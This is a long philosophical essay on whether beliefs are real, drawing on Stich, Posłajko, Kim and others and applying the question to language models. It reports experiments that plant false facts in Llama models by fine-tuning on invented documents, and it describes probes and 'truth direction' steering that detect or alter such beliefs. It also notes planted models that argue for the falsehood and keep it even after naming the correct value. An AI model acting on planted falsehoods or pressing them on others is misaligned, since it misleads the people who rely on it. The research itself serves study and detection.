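They tried to plant each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The simplest was a prompt with arguments for the false fact, which they picked as the most convincing of 20. The second, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights directly to replace one association with another. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if the fact were true. The researchers mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the fact kept appearing in the model's output where it was irrelevant.

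To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the fact mattered but did not come up directly. For the false fact that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked for smart oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Models that had received the prompt or the documents used the false temperature widely. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Editing the weights directly worked poorly, often planting one consequence of a fact without the others.

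The researchers also tested how robustly the models held the planted claim. They told the models that someone had trained them on a falsehood and that they should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another AI argue against it for four rounds. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other AI. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, one model noted that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

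The documents worked least well for the most blatant falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By Schwitzgebel's standards, this is an in-between case. We can truthfully say that the model tends to calculate as if gravity followed an inverse cube law, but if we said without qualification that it believes this, we would expect it to defend the law, which it doesn't. The cake belief is a much better candidate for belief because it held up both when used and when challenged.

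The success rates should be interpreted cautiously. Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers, which are what one would expect from a half-held belief. The most recent false events were also easy to plant, because the untrained model often already found them likely. The true versions, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, had been surprising news.

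Slocum and colleagues then trained a probe on the models' internal activity to separate true from false statements on general subjects, and applied it to the planted facts. Whether the planted claim came from the prompt or the documents, the probe usually classified it as true and the correct claim as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. But prompted models often dropped the claim under pressure, so a classification of "true" can't by itself establish a lasting belief. It may only indicate what the model is treating as true in that conversation.

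In a stricter test, researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They included 20 other facts in the test that they had not planted, and trained a new kind of probe to tell the planted falsehoods from everything else. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. It caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events, mistaking them for genuine knowledge.

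The model may believe a planted fact even if the probe can pick it out. The researchers found signs that the probe was responding to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal or unusual a statement seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, perhaps because the language models that wrote them kept remarking on how unexpected the false facts were. The probe may have been picking up this tone. Similarly, a person might remember something they read in a breathless magazine article differently from a fact they learned at school, but believe both equally firmly.

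## Testing whether those who share a belief are alike

Suppose that, by ordinary standards, Sydney and her flatmate both believe that the fridge is empty. Their belief meets the similarity criterion only if sharing it gives them something else in common. The criterion also applies to beliefs as a class, and the class could meet it even if particular beliefs did not. Fingerprints, for example, are similar as a class because they all form in much the same way and last for life, even though no two have the same pattern. Similarly, psychologists might find that people store and revise all their beliefs by the same processes, even if no two people's beliefs about Kennedy have much in common.

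### Mrs. T and McKinley

The best-known case against the view that people who share a belief are alike comes from the American philosopher Stephen Stich. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (Stich, 1983) describes Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her, and in her sixties she often talked about it. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, at first forgetting things like where she had left her knitting, and later what a president does. A few weeks before her death, she still answered "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what had happened to him. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died.

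Almost everyone Stich asked said that Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated after disease had erased most of her memories. This is awkward for the view that beliefs are inner sentences, each identified by its causal potential, meaning what it would do in combination with other sentences. Stich imagines Mrs. T's memories as sentences on a tiny screen in her head, with almost all of them now erased. The McKinley sentence is still there, and if someone restored the others, it would lead her to the same conclusions as before. She therefore still has the belief by the causal standard. Most people disagree because they take into account what else she believes.

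Stich reports that Mrs. T clearly believed it before she fell ill and clearly did not at the end. The period in between is harder to judge. In the next chapter of the same book, *A Content Theory of Belief*, he argues that there was no point at which she stopped believing it. Her state gradually became less like the one other people express with those words. Stich concludes that to call two beliefs the same is to judge them similar, and he distinguishes three kinds of similarity. The last column below applies them to Mrs. T.

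| Kind of similarity | Two beliefs are alike if | Mrs. T near death and a healthy historian |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pattern | They would interact in the same way with perceptions, other mental states and behaviour | Alike, if she has lost only memories |
| Surrounding beliefs | They belong to similar networks of other beliefs | Very different |
| Reference | The believers' words pick out the same things | Alike for "McKinley", if a name's history fixes whom it refers to |

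The kind of similarity that matters depends on why we are asking. Stich compares this to asking whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba. The answer is Canada in a conversation about climate and Cuba in one about political systems. He also imagines two quiz-show producers choosing a grand-prize question for Alice, a young contestant they don't want to win. One suggests asking for Einstein's equation, and the other objects that Alice knows that E = mc². If she had to use the equation to solve a problem instead, we would be inclined to say that she didn't know it, although nothing about her had changed.

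The lack of a sharp boundary does little harm to realism, since acids and species don't have sharp boundaries either. Our verdict also changes with our interests, which is more worrying because objective likeness shouldn't depend on who is asking. But the speaker's purpose may only select which similarity is meant. The Soviet Union's climate resembled Canada's whatever people were discussing, and each of Stich's three similarities could be just as objective. "Alice and the physicist share a belief" may therefore report a real likeness, as long as it is clear which one the speaker means.

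### Whether a finer description helps

Few believers are like Mrs. T, but the scholar and the bored student who both believe that Kennedy went to Harvard are ordinary people. Horowitz agrees with Posłajko that everyday descriptions of beliefs are too loose to pick out people who are alike in any interesting way. He thinks this is because the descriptions are incomplete. We might say more fully that the scholar, Sam, believes that JFK, who was president from 1961 until his assassination in 1963, excelled in his studies at Harvard, while the student, Tom, believes that an American president named JFK went to Harvard. If so, they have different beliefs, and we can't use their differences to judge whether people who share a belief are alike.

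Alternatively, the extra details might belong to Sam's other beliefs. Horowitz argues that Sam and Tom would then share a belief, and that we should look only at what this belief contributes to their behaviour. Sam can talk about Kennedy for hours because of everything else he knows and cares about. To isolate the shared belief's contribution, we would have to ask what Tom would do if he had Sam's other beliefs and desires. If he would do the same as Sam, something with a similar structure and function probably underlies the belief in both of them, even if their brains differ physically.

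Posłajko replies that once we stop relying on everyday attributions, we have no standard for how finely to divide beliefs. He believed that Birmingham is north of Oxford before he had visited either city and after he had seen both, and he still believes it now that his memories of England are fading. We could count this as one belief, two, or three. If we divided beliefs finely enough, no two people would ever share one, and no one would hold the same belief at two times. Horowitz considers dividing beliefs by behaviour, but Posłajko thinks this is circular. If we say that people share a belief only when they are disposed to behave alike, we can't then discover that people who share a belief are disposed to behave alike.

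We can avoid the circularity by sorting people by one kind of evidence and checking whether they are alike in another. For example, we could ask people where Kennedy studied, then see whether those who say "Harvard" are more surprised than the rest by a photograph of him among Yale's graduates. Smolin and Wilder did something similar when they predicted a language model's decisions from its answers about how likely something was, though they were testing whether a model was consistent with itself, not whether different believers are alike.

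The charge that the divisions are arbitrary is harder to answer. Horowitz's second argument avoids it by keeping the everyday description, but oddly implies that Mrs. T still shares the historian's belief, because she would behave as the historian does if she regained the other memories the historian has. Horowitz may have found a real similarity, but it isn't the one people rely on when they say who believes what.

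### Brain activity in people who interpret a story alike

Neuroscientists have some evidence that people who share a belief also have similar brain activity. In *Same Story, Different Story* (2017), Yaara Yeshurun and colleagues scanned two groups while they listened to the same J. D. Salinger story. In the story, a husband phones a friend late at night because his wife hasn't come home, and a woman is in bed beside the friend. The researchers had told one group that the wife was having an affair with the friend, and the other that she was faithful and her husband was paranoid.

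In several higher-level brain areas, people who shared an interpretation responded more similarly than people with opposing ones. These areas included the default-mode network, a set of regions that tend to be active when people follow a story or think about others. The groups' responses also differed more at moments in the story when their interpretations were further apart. Nguyen, Vanderwal and Hasson (2019) showed people an animation of moving shapes and let them form their own interpretations. Those who understood it more similarly again had more similar activity in the default-mode network.

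Yeshurun's experiment is a good test because both groups heard the same words, and the researchers didn't use brain activity to decide who believed what. It counts against the strongest form of non-realism, which holds that sharing a belief reflects no objective similarity at all. But the people in each group had learned the same thing in the same way a few minutes earlier, whereas Posłajko's scholar and student seem so unlike because they learned about Kennedy in very different ways. A belief about an affair also affects whom a listener sympathises with and which remarks stand out, so the similar brain activity may reflect shared feelings and attention more than a shared belief.

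### What would make beliefs a natural kind

Whether beliefs form a natural kind depends partly on what a natural kind is. The debate about belief draws on three accounts.

| Account | What makes a category a natural kind | What beliefs would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden essence (Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke) | All members have the same underlying structure, as all gold atoms have 79 protons | The same inner make-up in every case |
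| Property cluster (Richard Boyd) | Members tend to share many properties because some mechanism keeps these together, as natural selection does in a species | Shared properties, and a mechanism that maintains them |
| Projectibility (Muhammad Ali Khalidi) | The category supports robust and surprising generalisations, with or without a single mechanism behind them | Generalisations that go beyond the definition of belief |

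Beliefs almost certainly fail the first test, because creatures as different from us as Rudolfo the alien could have them. But Horowitz points out that many biological properties and all properties of software would fail it too. Posłajko also thinks the hidden-essence test is a poor fit for psychology, so the argument is about the other two tests.

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) argue that psychologists have already found the generalisations that projectibility requires. They define belief by the laws that govern how people acquire, store and change their beliefs, which they expect psychologists to discover. Their main example is cognitive dissonance. People who meet evidence against something they believe find the conflict unpleasant and try to get rid of it.

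In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs, which was extremely boring. They then offered each person $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the task was fun. Afterwards, those who had received $1 said they liked the task more than those who had received $20 did. On the dissonance account, people who got $20 knew they had lied, but for a good reason. Those who got $1 had no such excuse, so their lie conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which meant that they hadn't lied.

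This is the sort of surprising result that would make belief a natural kind, since we couldn't predict from the ordinary standards for believing that a smaller bribe will change more minds. But the result may not be reliable. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a test of a related experiment, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote essays arguing against their own opinions. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, but the researchers found no significant difference between those with more and less choice. Writing such an essay did affect people's attitudes, compared with writing a neutral one, though perhaps they had simply persuaded themselves. Even a reliable law of this kind might apply to likes and dislikes as well as to beliefs, in which case it wouldn't set beliefs apart.

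Posłajko's book is more sceptical of the science, in a passage that Zawidzki quotes. Cognitive scientists have not converged on criteria for detecting beliefs, and they use the concept for many theoretical purposes. Posłajko suspects that "belief" labels several mechanisms of different kinds. Philosophers often discuss the designer of a glass skywalk who has done the calculations and sincerely says it is safe, but hesitates to step onto it. If belief is a natural kind, there should be a fact about whether she believes the skywalk is safe. If the word covers several mechanisms, one may control what she says and another whether she steps forward, and no further fact determines which is her belief.

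Zawidzki's argument from everyday predictions, such as the detective's, also applies here, since Khalidi requires only projectibility. To find out how much the category contributes to the success of these predictions, we would need to compare predictions made using belief attributions with predictions made from the same evidence without them.

### Whether people recognise more than one kind of belief

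Research has produced conflicting results about whether beliefs respond to evidence and whether people can choose them, which could be explained if there were more than one kind of belief. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, discuss the idea that "epistemic" beliefs serve to represent the world accurately, while others mainly serve purposes such as loyalty, identity or comfort. In three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States, they tested whether ordinary people make this distinction when they think about other people.

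In one of their stories, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity. In one version, Adam doubts it because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, and strong evidence would convince him. In the other, he doubts it out of loyalty, and even strong evidence would hardly move him. Either way, he believes that John did not steal the money. After reading one version of this or a similar story, participants made three choices:

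- *Verb:* whether it is more natural to say that Adam "thinks" or "believes" that John is innocent.
- *Probability:* whether it is natural to describe his belief as a percentage chance.
- *Control:* whether he "decided to believe" it or "decided whether to believe" it.

Participants who read about a loyal belief were more likely to choose "believes", to reject the percentage and to choose "decided to believe". These differences remained after Vesga and colleagues controlled for how certain the character seemed. In a second study, participants inferred the kind of belief from the wording. For example, they expected someone who said there was a 98% chance of alien life on Earth to be more willing to change their mind than someone who simply said there was alien life on Earth. In a third study, participants also predicted different behaviour from the two kinds of believer.

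All three studies examine people's concept of belief, not belief itself. As Vesga and colleagues say, the claim that people distinguish two kinds of belief is logically independent of the claim that two kinds exist. They think the first claim indirectly supports the second, because a distinction that people use to predict behaviour may well track a real difference. That is plausible, but people also make confident predictions from distinctions that don't track a real difference, such as star signs.

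If there are two kinds of belief, each could be a natural kind even if belief in general is not. Something like this happened with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. We could then learn more from hearing that Adam believes out of loyalty that John is innocent than from hearing only that he believes it.

### Belief as a social role

Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, argues that the search for likeness inside believers or in their behaviour misses what makes beliefs a kind. In his example, Alicja says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Jan and Lena may have no deep inner likeness, but they both act, think and feel in ways that fit Alicja's model of someone with this belief. Similarly, poisons vary widely in their chemistry, but they are all harmful to living things, and nobody would conclude that poison isn't real.

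Curry argues that the success of a belief attribution often depends on its being true. When Alicja bets on which team Jan and Lena will back, she is likely to lose her money if she is wrong about what they believe. So the explanation of her success has to mention something about them as well as about her. Curry is replying to the sceptic who might say that only the attributions have effects, just as accusations of witchcraft had terrible effects although there were no witches.

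Drawing on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, Zawidzki adds a mechanism of the kind that Boyd's account requires. On this view, to believe something is to take on a social role with commitments. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is committed to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and other people will object if she denies it. Because communities train people to meet such commitments, their members become more predictable. This also explains why, when someone's behavior doesn't fit a belief we have attributed to him, we can defend the attribution by asking him to act consistently with it, which we can't do with a medical diagnosis. If a man says his team will lose and then bets on it to win, we needn't conclude that we were wrong about his belief. We can ask him to explain himself or change his bet.

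Posłajko accepts that believing something is a kind of social role, but thinks that little follows from it. Someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to swim, or may jump in because she likes cold water. We also make allowances for weak will, odd desires and unusual background assumptions. So there is very little a person must do to count as believing that the sea is cold, beyond saying so or nodding at the right moment. He also objects that Curry confuses being true with being projectible, since claims about who is a head of state can be true without being projectible.

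Posłajko's second objection is stronger. Fitting Alicja's model makes her attribution true, so it can't also be the further likeness that a natural kind needs. Poison has the same problem. The trait all poisons share, doing harm, is already in the definition, so "poison" may be no more of a natural kind than "valve".

The sea example is less convincing. It shows that we can't predict much from a belief alone, but the effects of most causes depend on circumstances. If we know that two people both hate cold water, learning that only one of them believes the sea is cold helps us a lot in predicting who will swim. Curry could also say that Alicja usually sees only part of the pattern. She hears Jan say that Poland will qualify, and predicts that he will book a flight. If predictions like this regularly succeed for many people and many beliefs, the category is projectible. Curry admits that he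 has no decisive proof, and Posłajko says that his own critics are optimistic about future findings but have offered no evidence.

### Comparing AI systems with one another and with people

With AI systems, we first have to choose which believers to compare. Two instances of one model have the same weights, so we already know they are alike in what they learned from training. Comparing two different models, or a model and a person, is more informative. In either case, researchers can compare their answers or their internal activity.

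Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that two systems are alike than shared correct answers, because both systems can be right for unrelated reasons. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, the figure would be about 33%. That baseline is probably too low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still, the result suggests that we can often learn something about one model's errors by studying another's. Similar training data may be sustaining these similarities, much as Boyd's account requires.

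Internal activity is harder to compare because two models may produce lists of numbers of different lengths, and the hundredth number in one has no special connection with the hundredth in the other. Researchers therefore compare relations within each model, such as which statements produce similar activity. One common measure takes the distance between every pair of statements in each model and correlates the two sets of distances. Another finds each statement's nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two models have in common.

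These measures can give opposite verdicts. Suppose we could summarise two models' activity for six statements as positions on a line:

| Statement | Position in model A | Position in model B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1: Kennedy went to Harvard | 0 | 0 | K2 | K3 |
| K2: Kennedy was president | 1 | 3 | K1 | K3 |
| K3: Kennedy was a senator | 3 | 1 | K2 | K1 |
| C1: Cakes bake at 350°F | 20 | 20 | C2 | C3 |
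| C2: Ovens need preheating | 21 | 23 | C1 | C3 |
| C3: Flour contains gluten | 23 | 21 | C2 | C1 |

The six statements form 15 pairs, and the correlation between the pairs' distances in A and in B is 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. By this measure the models are almost identical, because both place the statements about Kennedy far from those about baking. But none of the six statements has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so by that measure they don't agree at all. The correlation mostly reflects how the models separate topics, and the nearest-neighbour comparison how they arrange statements within a topic. As with the Soviet Union, Canada and Cuba, we have to say which likeness we mean.

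The choice of measure has mattered in the debate over *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. They found that better language models had representations more similar to those of image models, but the highest score, measured by overlap between nearest neighbours, was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this score reflected weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

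Later tests have supported part of the hypothesis. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the codes had no common structure. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger size alone can raise networks' similarity scores. After they corrected for this, the convergence largely disappeared on measures of overall structure, but the same items were still neighbours in different models.

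Comparisons with people have also had mixed results. Du and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects, and found that the models' judgements organised 1,854 objects much as people's do. Other researchers use a language model's internal activity to predict the brain activity of someone reading the same sentences. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) warned that some of the apparent success of these predictions is spurious. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken close together look alike. Under a testing method from earlier studies, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

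Even a perfect score on any of these comparisons would be weak evidence of shared belief, because two historians who disagree about whether Kennedy went to Harvard may have very similar ideas of Kennedy and of Harvard. To test whether people who share a belief are alike, we need to compare them with people who don't hold it, as Yeshurun and colleagues did.

Researchers could run this test on AI systems by planting a false belief, as Slocum and colleagues did with the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. They could train several different models to believe the claim and train others on documents that describe it as a common mistake, so that both groups had read about the same temperature. Then they could give every model the same story about a bakery. If the internal activity of two believers were more alike than that of a believer and a non-believer, even when the believers had learned the claim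 from different documents, then models that share the belief would be alike in more than the answers used to attribute it to them.

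## Testing whether the belief explains behaviour causally

Beliefs meet Posłajko's second criterion if causal explanations of behaviour need them. If they do, an explanation of Sydney's walk to the fridge that left out her belief about the beer would miss part of why she walked. Internal similarity isn't enough to meet this criterion, because two models that share a planted belief about cake might be alike inside even if the belief isn't why they write the oven code they do.

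Posłajko requires beliefs to be causally relevant to behaviour, which roughly means that the behaviour would have been different if the belief had been different. He prefers this to a looser or stricter standard because it leaves open whether beliefs pass. If the standard required causation at the most fundamental level, even hearts and earthquakes might fail it along with beliefs.

### Kim's exclusion argument

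The best-known argument that beliefs do no causal work comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who built on an argument Norman Malcolm gave in 1968. It is aimed at people who think that beliefs depend on the brain but are not identical to brain states. Applied to Sydney, it has five premises:

1. *Believing that there is beer in the fridge is not the same property as being in a particular brain state.* Rudolfo the alien could believe it too, with nothing like Sydney's neurons.
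2. *Beliefs depend on physical states.* Sydney's belief could not have been different unless something physical had been different as well.
3. *Physics leaves no gaps.* If a physical event has a cause, it has a physical cause that is enough to bring it about. The movement of Sydney's legs is a physical event, so some state of her neurons was enough.
4. *A sufficient cause excludes others.* If her neurons were enough to move her legs, then no other property was also a cause at that moment. The only exceptions are cases of double causation, as when two assassins' bullets reach the heart together.
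5. *Ordinary actions are not cases of double causation.* It would be an extraordinary coincidence if every action had two independent causes that always arrived at the same time.

It follows that Sydney's brain state moved her legs and her belief did not. Kim thought this would be disastrous, because mental states that cause nothing might as well not exist. He wanted philosophers to avoid the conclusion by giving up the first premise and bringing beliefs closer to physical states.

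The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Two assassins act independently, but under the second premise Sydney's belief and her brain state can't. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the argument also seems to apply far beyond the mind. If her neurons rule out her belief as a cause, the atoms in her neurons may rule out the neurons in the same way. Kim had a reply to this, but the worry is still a good reason not to judge beliefs by the strictest sense of "cause", since we learn little about beliefs from a test that neurons might also fail.

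### The reply from difference-making

The philosopher of science James Woodward holds that explaining something causally means saying what would have happened if things had been different. On his interventionist account, one factor causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. We can test whether Sydney's belief causes her to go to the fridge by changing the belief, for example by having her flatmate text her that the beer is gone, and seeing whether she still goes.

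This doesn't yet decide between the belief and the brain state, since the text message changes both. Stephen Yablo suggested choosing the cause that is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes everything that mattered and nothing else. His example is a pigeon trained to peck at red things, which pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the better explanation is that the triangle was red.

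Christian List and Peter Menzies turned a similar idea into a test. In their test, a property makes the difference to an action if the action would happen with the property but not without it. Suppose Sydney's brain could be in any of four states when she wants a beer. In states A and B she believes there is beer in the fridge, and in C and D she believes there is none. The table gives invented probabilities that she walks to the fridge, for two versions of Sydney.

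| Brain state | Belief about the fridge | Chance of going, first version | Chance of going, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | There is beer | 90% | 90% |
| B | There is beer | 90% | 30% |
| C | There is no beer | 10% | 10% |
| D | There is no beer | 10% | 10% |

Suppose she is in state A. In the first version, replacing A with B makes no difference, while replacing it with C or D lowers the chance that she goes to the fridge by 80 percentage points. If we learn only that she is no longer in A, and the other three states are equally likely, our best estimate is (90 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 37%, which is wrong for all three. If we learn that she no longer believes there is beer, we know the chance is 10%. The belief passes the test, at least roughly, but state A fails it because she might well have gone to the fridge without being in A. List and Menzies conclude that the belief can exclude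 the brain state, the reverse of what Kim had in mind.

In the second version, the belief predicts her behaviour poorly. Someone who knows only that she believes there is beer, and thinks A and B equally likely, would put the chance at 60%, although it is really either 90% or 30%, depending on her brain state. The brain state therefore explains something that the belief doesn't. Under interventionism, beliefs explain behaviour only if the different ways of having a belief lead to much the same behaviour, so this criterion depends more on similarity than it seems to. If the scholar and the student who both believe that Kennedy went to Harvard would react quite differently to the same question, their shared belief won't explain much of what either does.

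Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's definition of an intervention doesn't allow this experiment. Under that definition, an intervention on a factor must affect the outcome only through that factor, but nobody can change Sydney's belief without also changing her brain, which affects her legs. Woodward replied that the rule is meant to distinguish the effects of separate causes and doesn't apply to a factor and what it consists of. This seems right. We accept trials that test whether lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, even though doctors can't lower it while holding fixed the movements of every molecule in the blood.

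Kim's exclusion argument, even if sound, would not show that beliefs fail Posłajko's criterion. Kim could still say that making a difference is not the same as producing an effect, but the criterion doesn't require beliefs to produce effects.

### Whether the content does any work

Posłajko accepts the interventionist reply for the sake of argument but still denies that beliefs cause behaviour. Amir Horowitz sets out Posłajko's reasoning in *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), the *Studia Semiotyczne* special issue on Posłajko's book. Posłajko starts from the claim that what a belief is about never depends only on the believer's present inner state. Many philosophers think it depends partly on her surroundings. Posłajko argues that even philosophers who look only inside the believer must include the past events through which she acquired her concepts.

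Suppose someone shows you fake scientific evidence, and you give up one belief, adopt another, and act on it. In another possible world, you have a double who is in the same inner state but acquired his concepts differently, so his beliefs have different contents from yours. He sees the same fake evidence, his inner state changes just as yours did, and he does the same thing. Because the evidence could not alter either of your pasts, it changed only the inner state you share. That state therefore explains the action, whichever of the two contents goes with it.

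Similarly, a pound coin is genuine because a mint made it, but a vending machine responds only to its size, weight and metal, and would release the same can for a perfect forgery. The coin causes the can to drop, but not because it is genuine.

Horowitz agrees that the features that give a belief its content don't make it effective, but he denies that this stops beliefs from being causes. We can say that the belief is the inner state and that we pick it out by its history, just as the coin is a genuine pound and also triggers the machine. Or we can say with Posłajko that the belief is the inner state together with its history, in which case it isn't the cause. Horowitz thinks no fact about the mind could settle which is correct, so the choice is a matter of terminology.

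That is a fair criticism of the claim that beliefs are not causes, but it leaves a problem for a realist like Fodor, who wanted beliefs to cause behaviour according to their content. The argument is less damaging to him than it seems because it relies on comparing Sydney with a double who has a different history. When we explain her walk, we usually compare her with how she would have been if she had thought the fridge was empty. Her past is the same in both cases, and the change from "there is beer" to "there is no beer" comes with a change in her inner state that alters where she goes. Posłajko's argument shows that part of what fixes a belief's content makes no difference to her movements, not that differences in content never do.

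Horowitz concludes, more radically, that no inner state has any content. He argues that a theory's success supports only the parts that do the predicting, and that in folk psychology these are the logical forms of beliefs. A system that stores strings of the form "if P then Q" and "P" can derive "Q" from their shapes, whatever P and Q mean. Posłajko accepts that inner states cause behaviour and might have a structure like this. But he thinks it would take a "pre-established harmony" for that structure to match the sentences we use to attribute beliefs. He has a point, because nobody designed those sentences with access to the brain, but this is a reason to look for evidence of a match rather than to assume there is none.

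### Kozak's argument from the norms of reasoning

Piotr Kozak, a philosopher at the University of Białystok, argues for realism from the fact that people can learn to reason better. One norm of reasoning, *modus tollens*, permits us to infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". Kozak borrows a principle from the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt that a rule can apply to people only if they are able to follow it, so a law requiring drivers to exceed the speed of light would bind nobody.

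People sometimes follow *modus tollens*, but they find it difficult. In Peter Wason's selection task, a participant might see four cards showing 3, 8, blue and red. They have to say which cards to turn over to check that every card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. The answer is the 8 and the red card, because an even number behind the red would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of participants in the original study got it right, but Kozak's argument only requires that some did.

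Kozak argues that to follow the rule, someone must accept both the premises and the rule itself, which means believing them. They start with one set of beliefs and end with that set plus "not P". Something causal must connect the two sets, unless we accept a supernatural step. Kozak concludes that beliefs are causes. He adds that their contents must stay fairly stable, since nobody could follow a rule whose content kept changing. He doesn't think beliefs have to be inner sentences, and dispositionalists could accept his argument too.

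Posłajko thinks the argument is valid, so he rejects one of its premises. He distinguishes between whether a norm is in force and whether it can change what people do. We can judge someone's reasoning by the rules of logic without supposing that the person decided to follow them, just as people speak grammatical English without deciding to. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone could adopt a rule of logic by choice, since applying a newly accepted rule to a case already requires the ability to reason from rules to cases. Posłajko suggests that we pick up ways of reasoning through processes we don't control, and that criticism from others gradually improves our reasoning. He admits that it may be "a high price" to deny that people can intentionally adopt norms of reasoning.

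Even if we grant its premise, Kozak's argument doesn't quite establish its conclusion. It shows that a causal process leads from the old beliefs to the new one, but Posłajko already accepts that inner states do this. He disputes whether their contents matter. Still, Posłajko's account seems to suit slow learning better than quick learning. A student who hears once why the red card matters, and immediately applies the same reasoning to a problem about train tickets, appears to have changed what she does because of what she now believes. If people can often do this after a single explanation, it is harder to maintain that the content of the explanation played no part in the change.

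### Four conditions for a belief inside a language model

A language model is a better subject than Sydney for testing causal claims by intervention, because researchers can reset the model and run it again with one internal state changed. No one can replay Sydney's evening that way. Training a probe on the model is only the first step, since the probe may detect information that the model doesn't use.

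A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use. Suppose a toy network's internal activity consists of two numbers, both +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the network answers "true" whenever the second number is positive. A probe that reads only the first number will sort the statements perfectly. But switching the first number from +1 to −1 won't change any answers, because they depend only on the second number.

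*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It marks mostly true statements as true, on subjects where the model should know the answer | It does no better than guessing on capital cities |
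| Coherence | It treats reworded and logically related statements consistently | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Altering it changes no answers |

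Of the four criteria, only use concerns causation directly. The other three help to show that what the model uses is something like a belief rather than another feature that correlates with truth. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "accepted by most Westerners". An early probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell was accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probe on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained it on other negated sentences.

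Coherence doesn't solve this problem, because what most Westerners accept is also fairly coherent. Uniformity helps more, since a feature that happens to correlate with truth on one subject may not on another. But Herrmann and Levinstein adopt uniformity partly because it makes a representation useful to researchers, and they accept that a model might track truth in different ways on different subjects. So a lack of uniformity is weaker evidence against real beliefs than the model's failure to use the representation.

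One thought experiment about use involves telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it choose the newspaper, the representation is guiding its advice. In practice this is hard to test across many tasks, because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. True beliefs also help a model that is trying to deceive someone, and we can't say how changing a belief should change a model's behaviour unless we know what the model is trying to do.

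### Experiments that change a "truth direction"

We can think of a layer's activity as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the simplest method, researchers average the activity for true statements and for false ones and subtract:

d = (average for true statements) − (average for false statements)

The result *d* is a candidate truth direction. To intervene, they add a multiple of it to the activity *h* while the model is working:

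h′ = h + α · d

A positive α pushes the activity towards "true" and a negative one towards "false". If *d* is (2, 0) and the activity is (1, 5), then α = −1 changes it to (−1, 5).

Kenneth Li and colleagues reported an encouraging early result in 2023. They found parts of a small model called Alpaca whose activity differed between true and false answers. They then shifted that activity towards the pattern for true answers while the model answered questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful, so the model may have improved partly by becoming more cautious.

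An intervention can also change answers simply by disrupting the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a control for this, which compares how much the intervention changes the log-probability of correct words and of random words. If a push towards truth raised the log-probability of correct words by 0.9 and of random words by 0.7, for example, only the difference of 0.2 would be evidence that the direction is related to truth.

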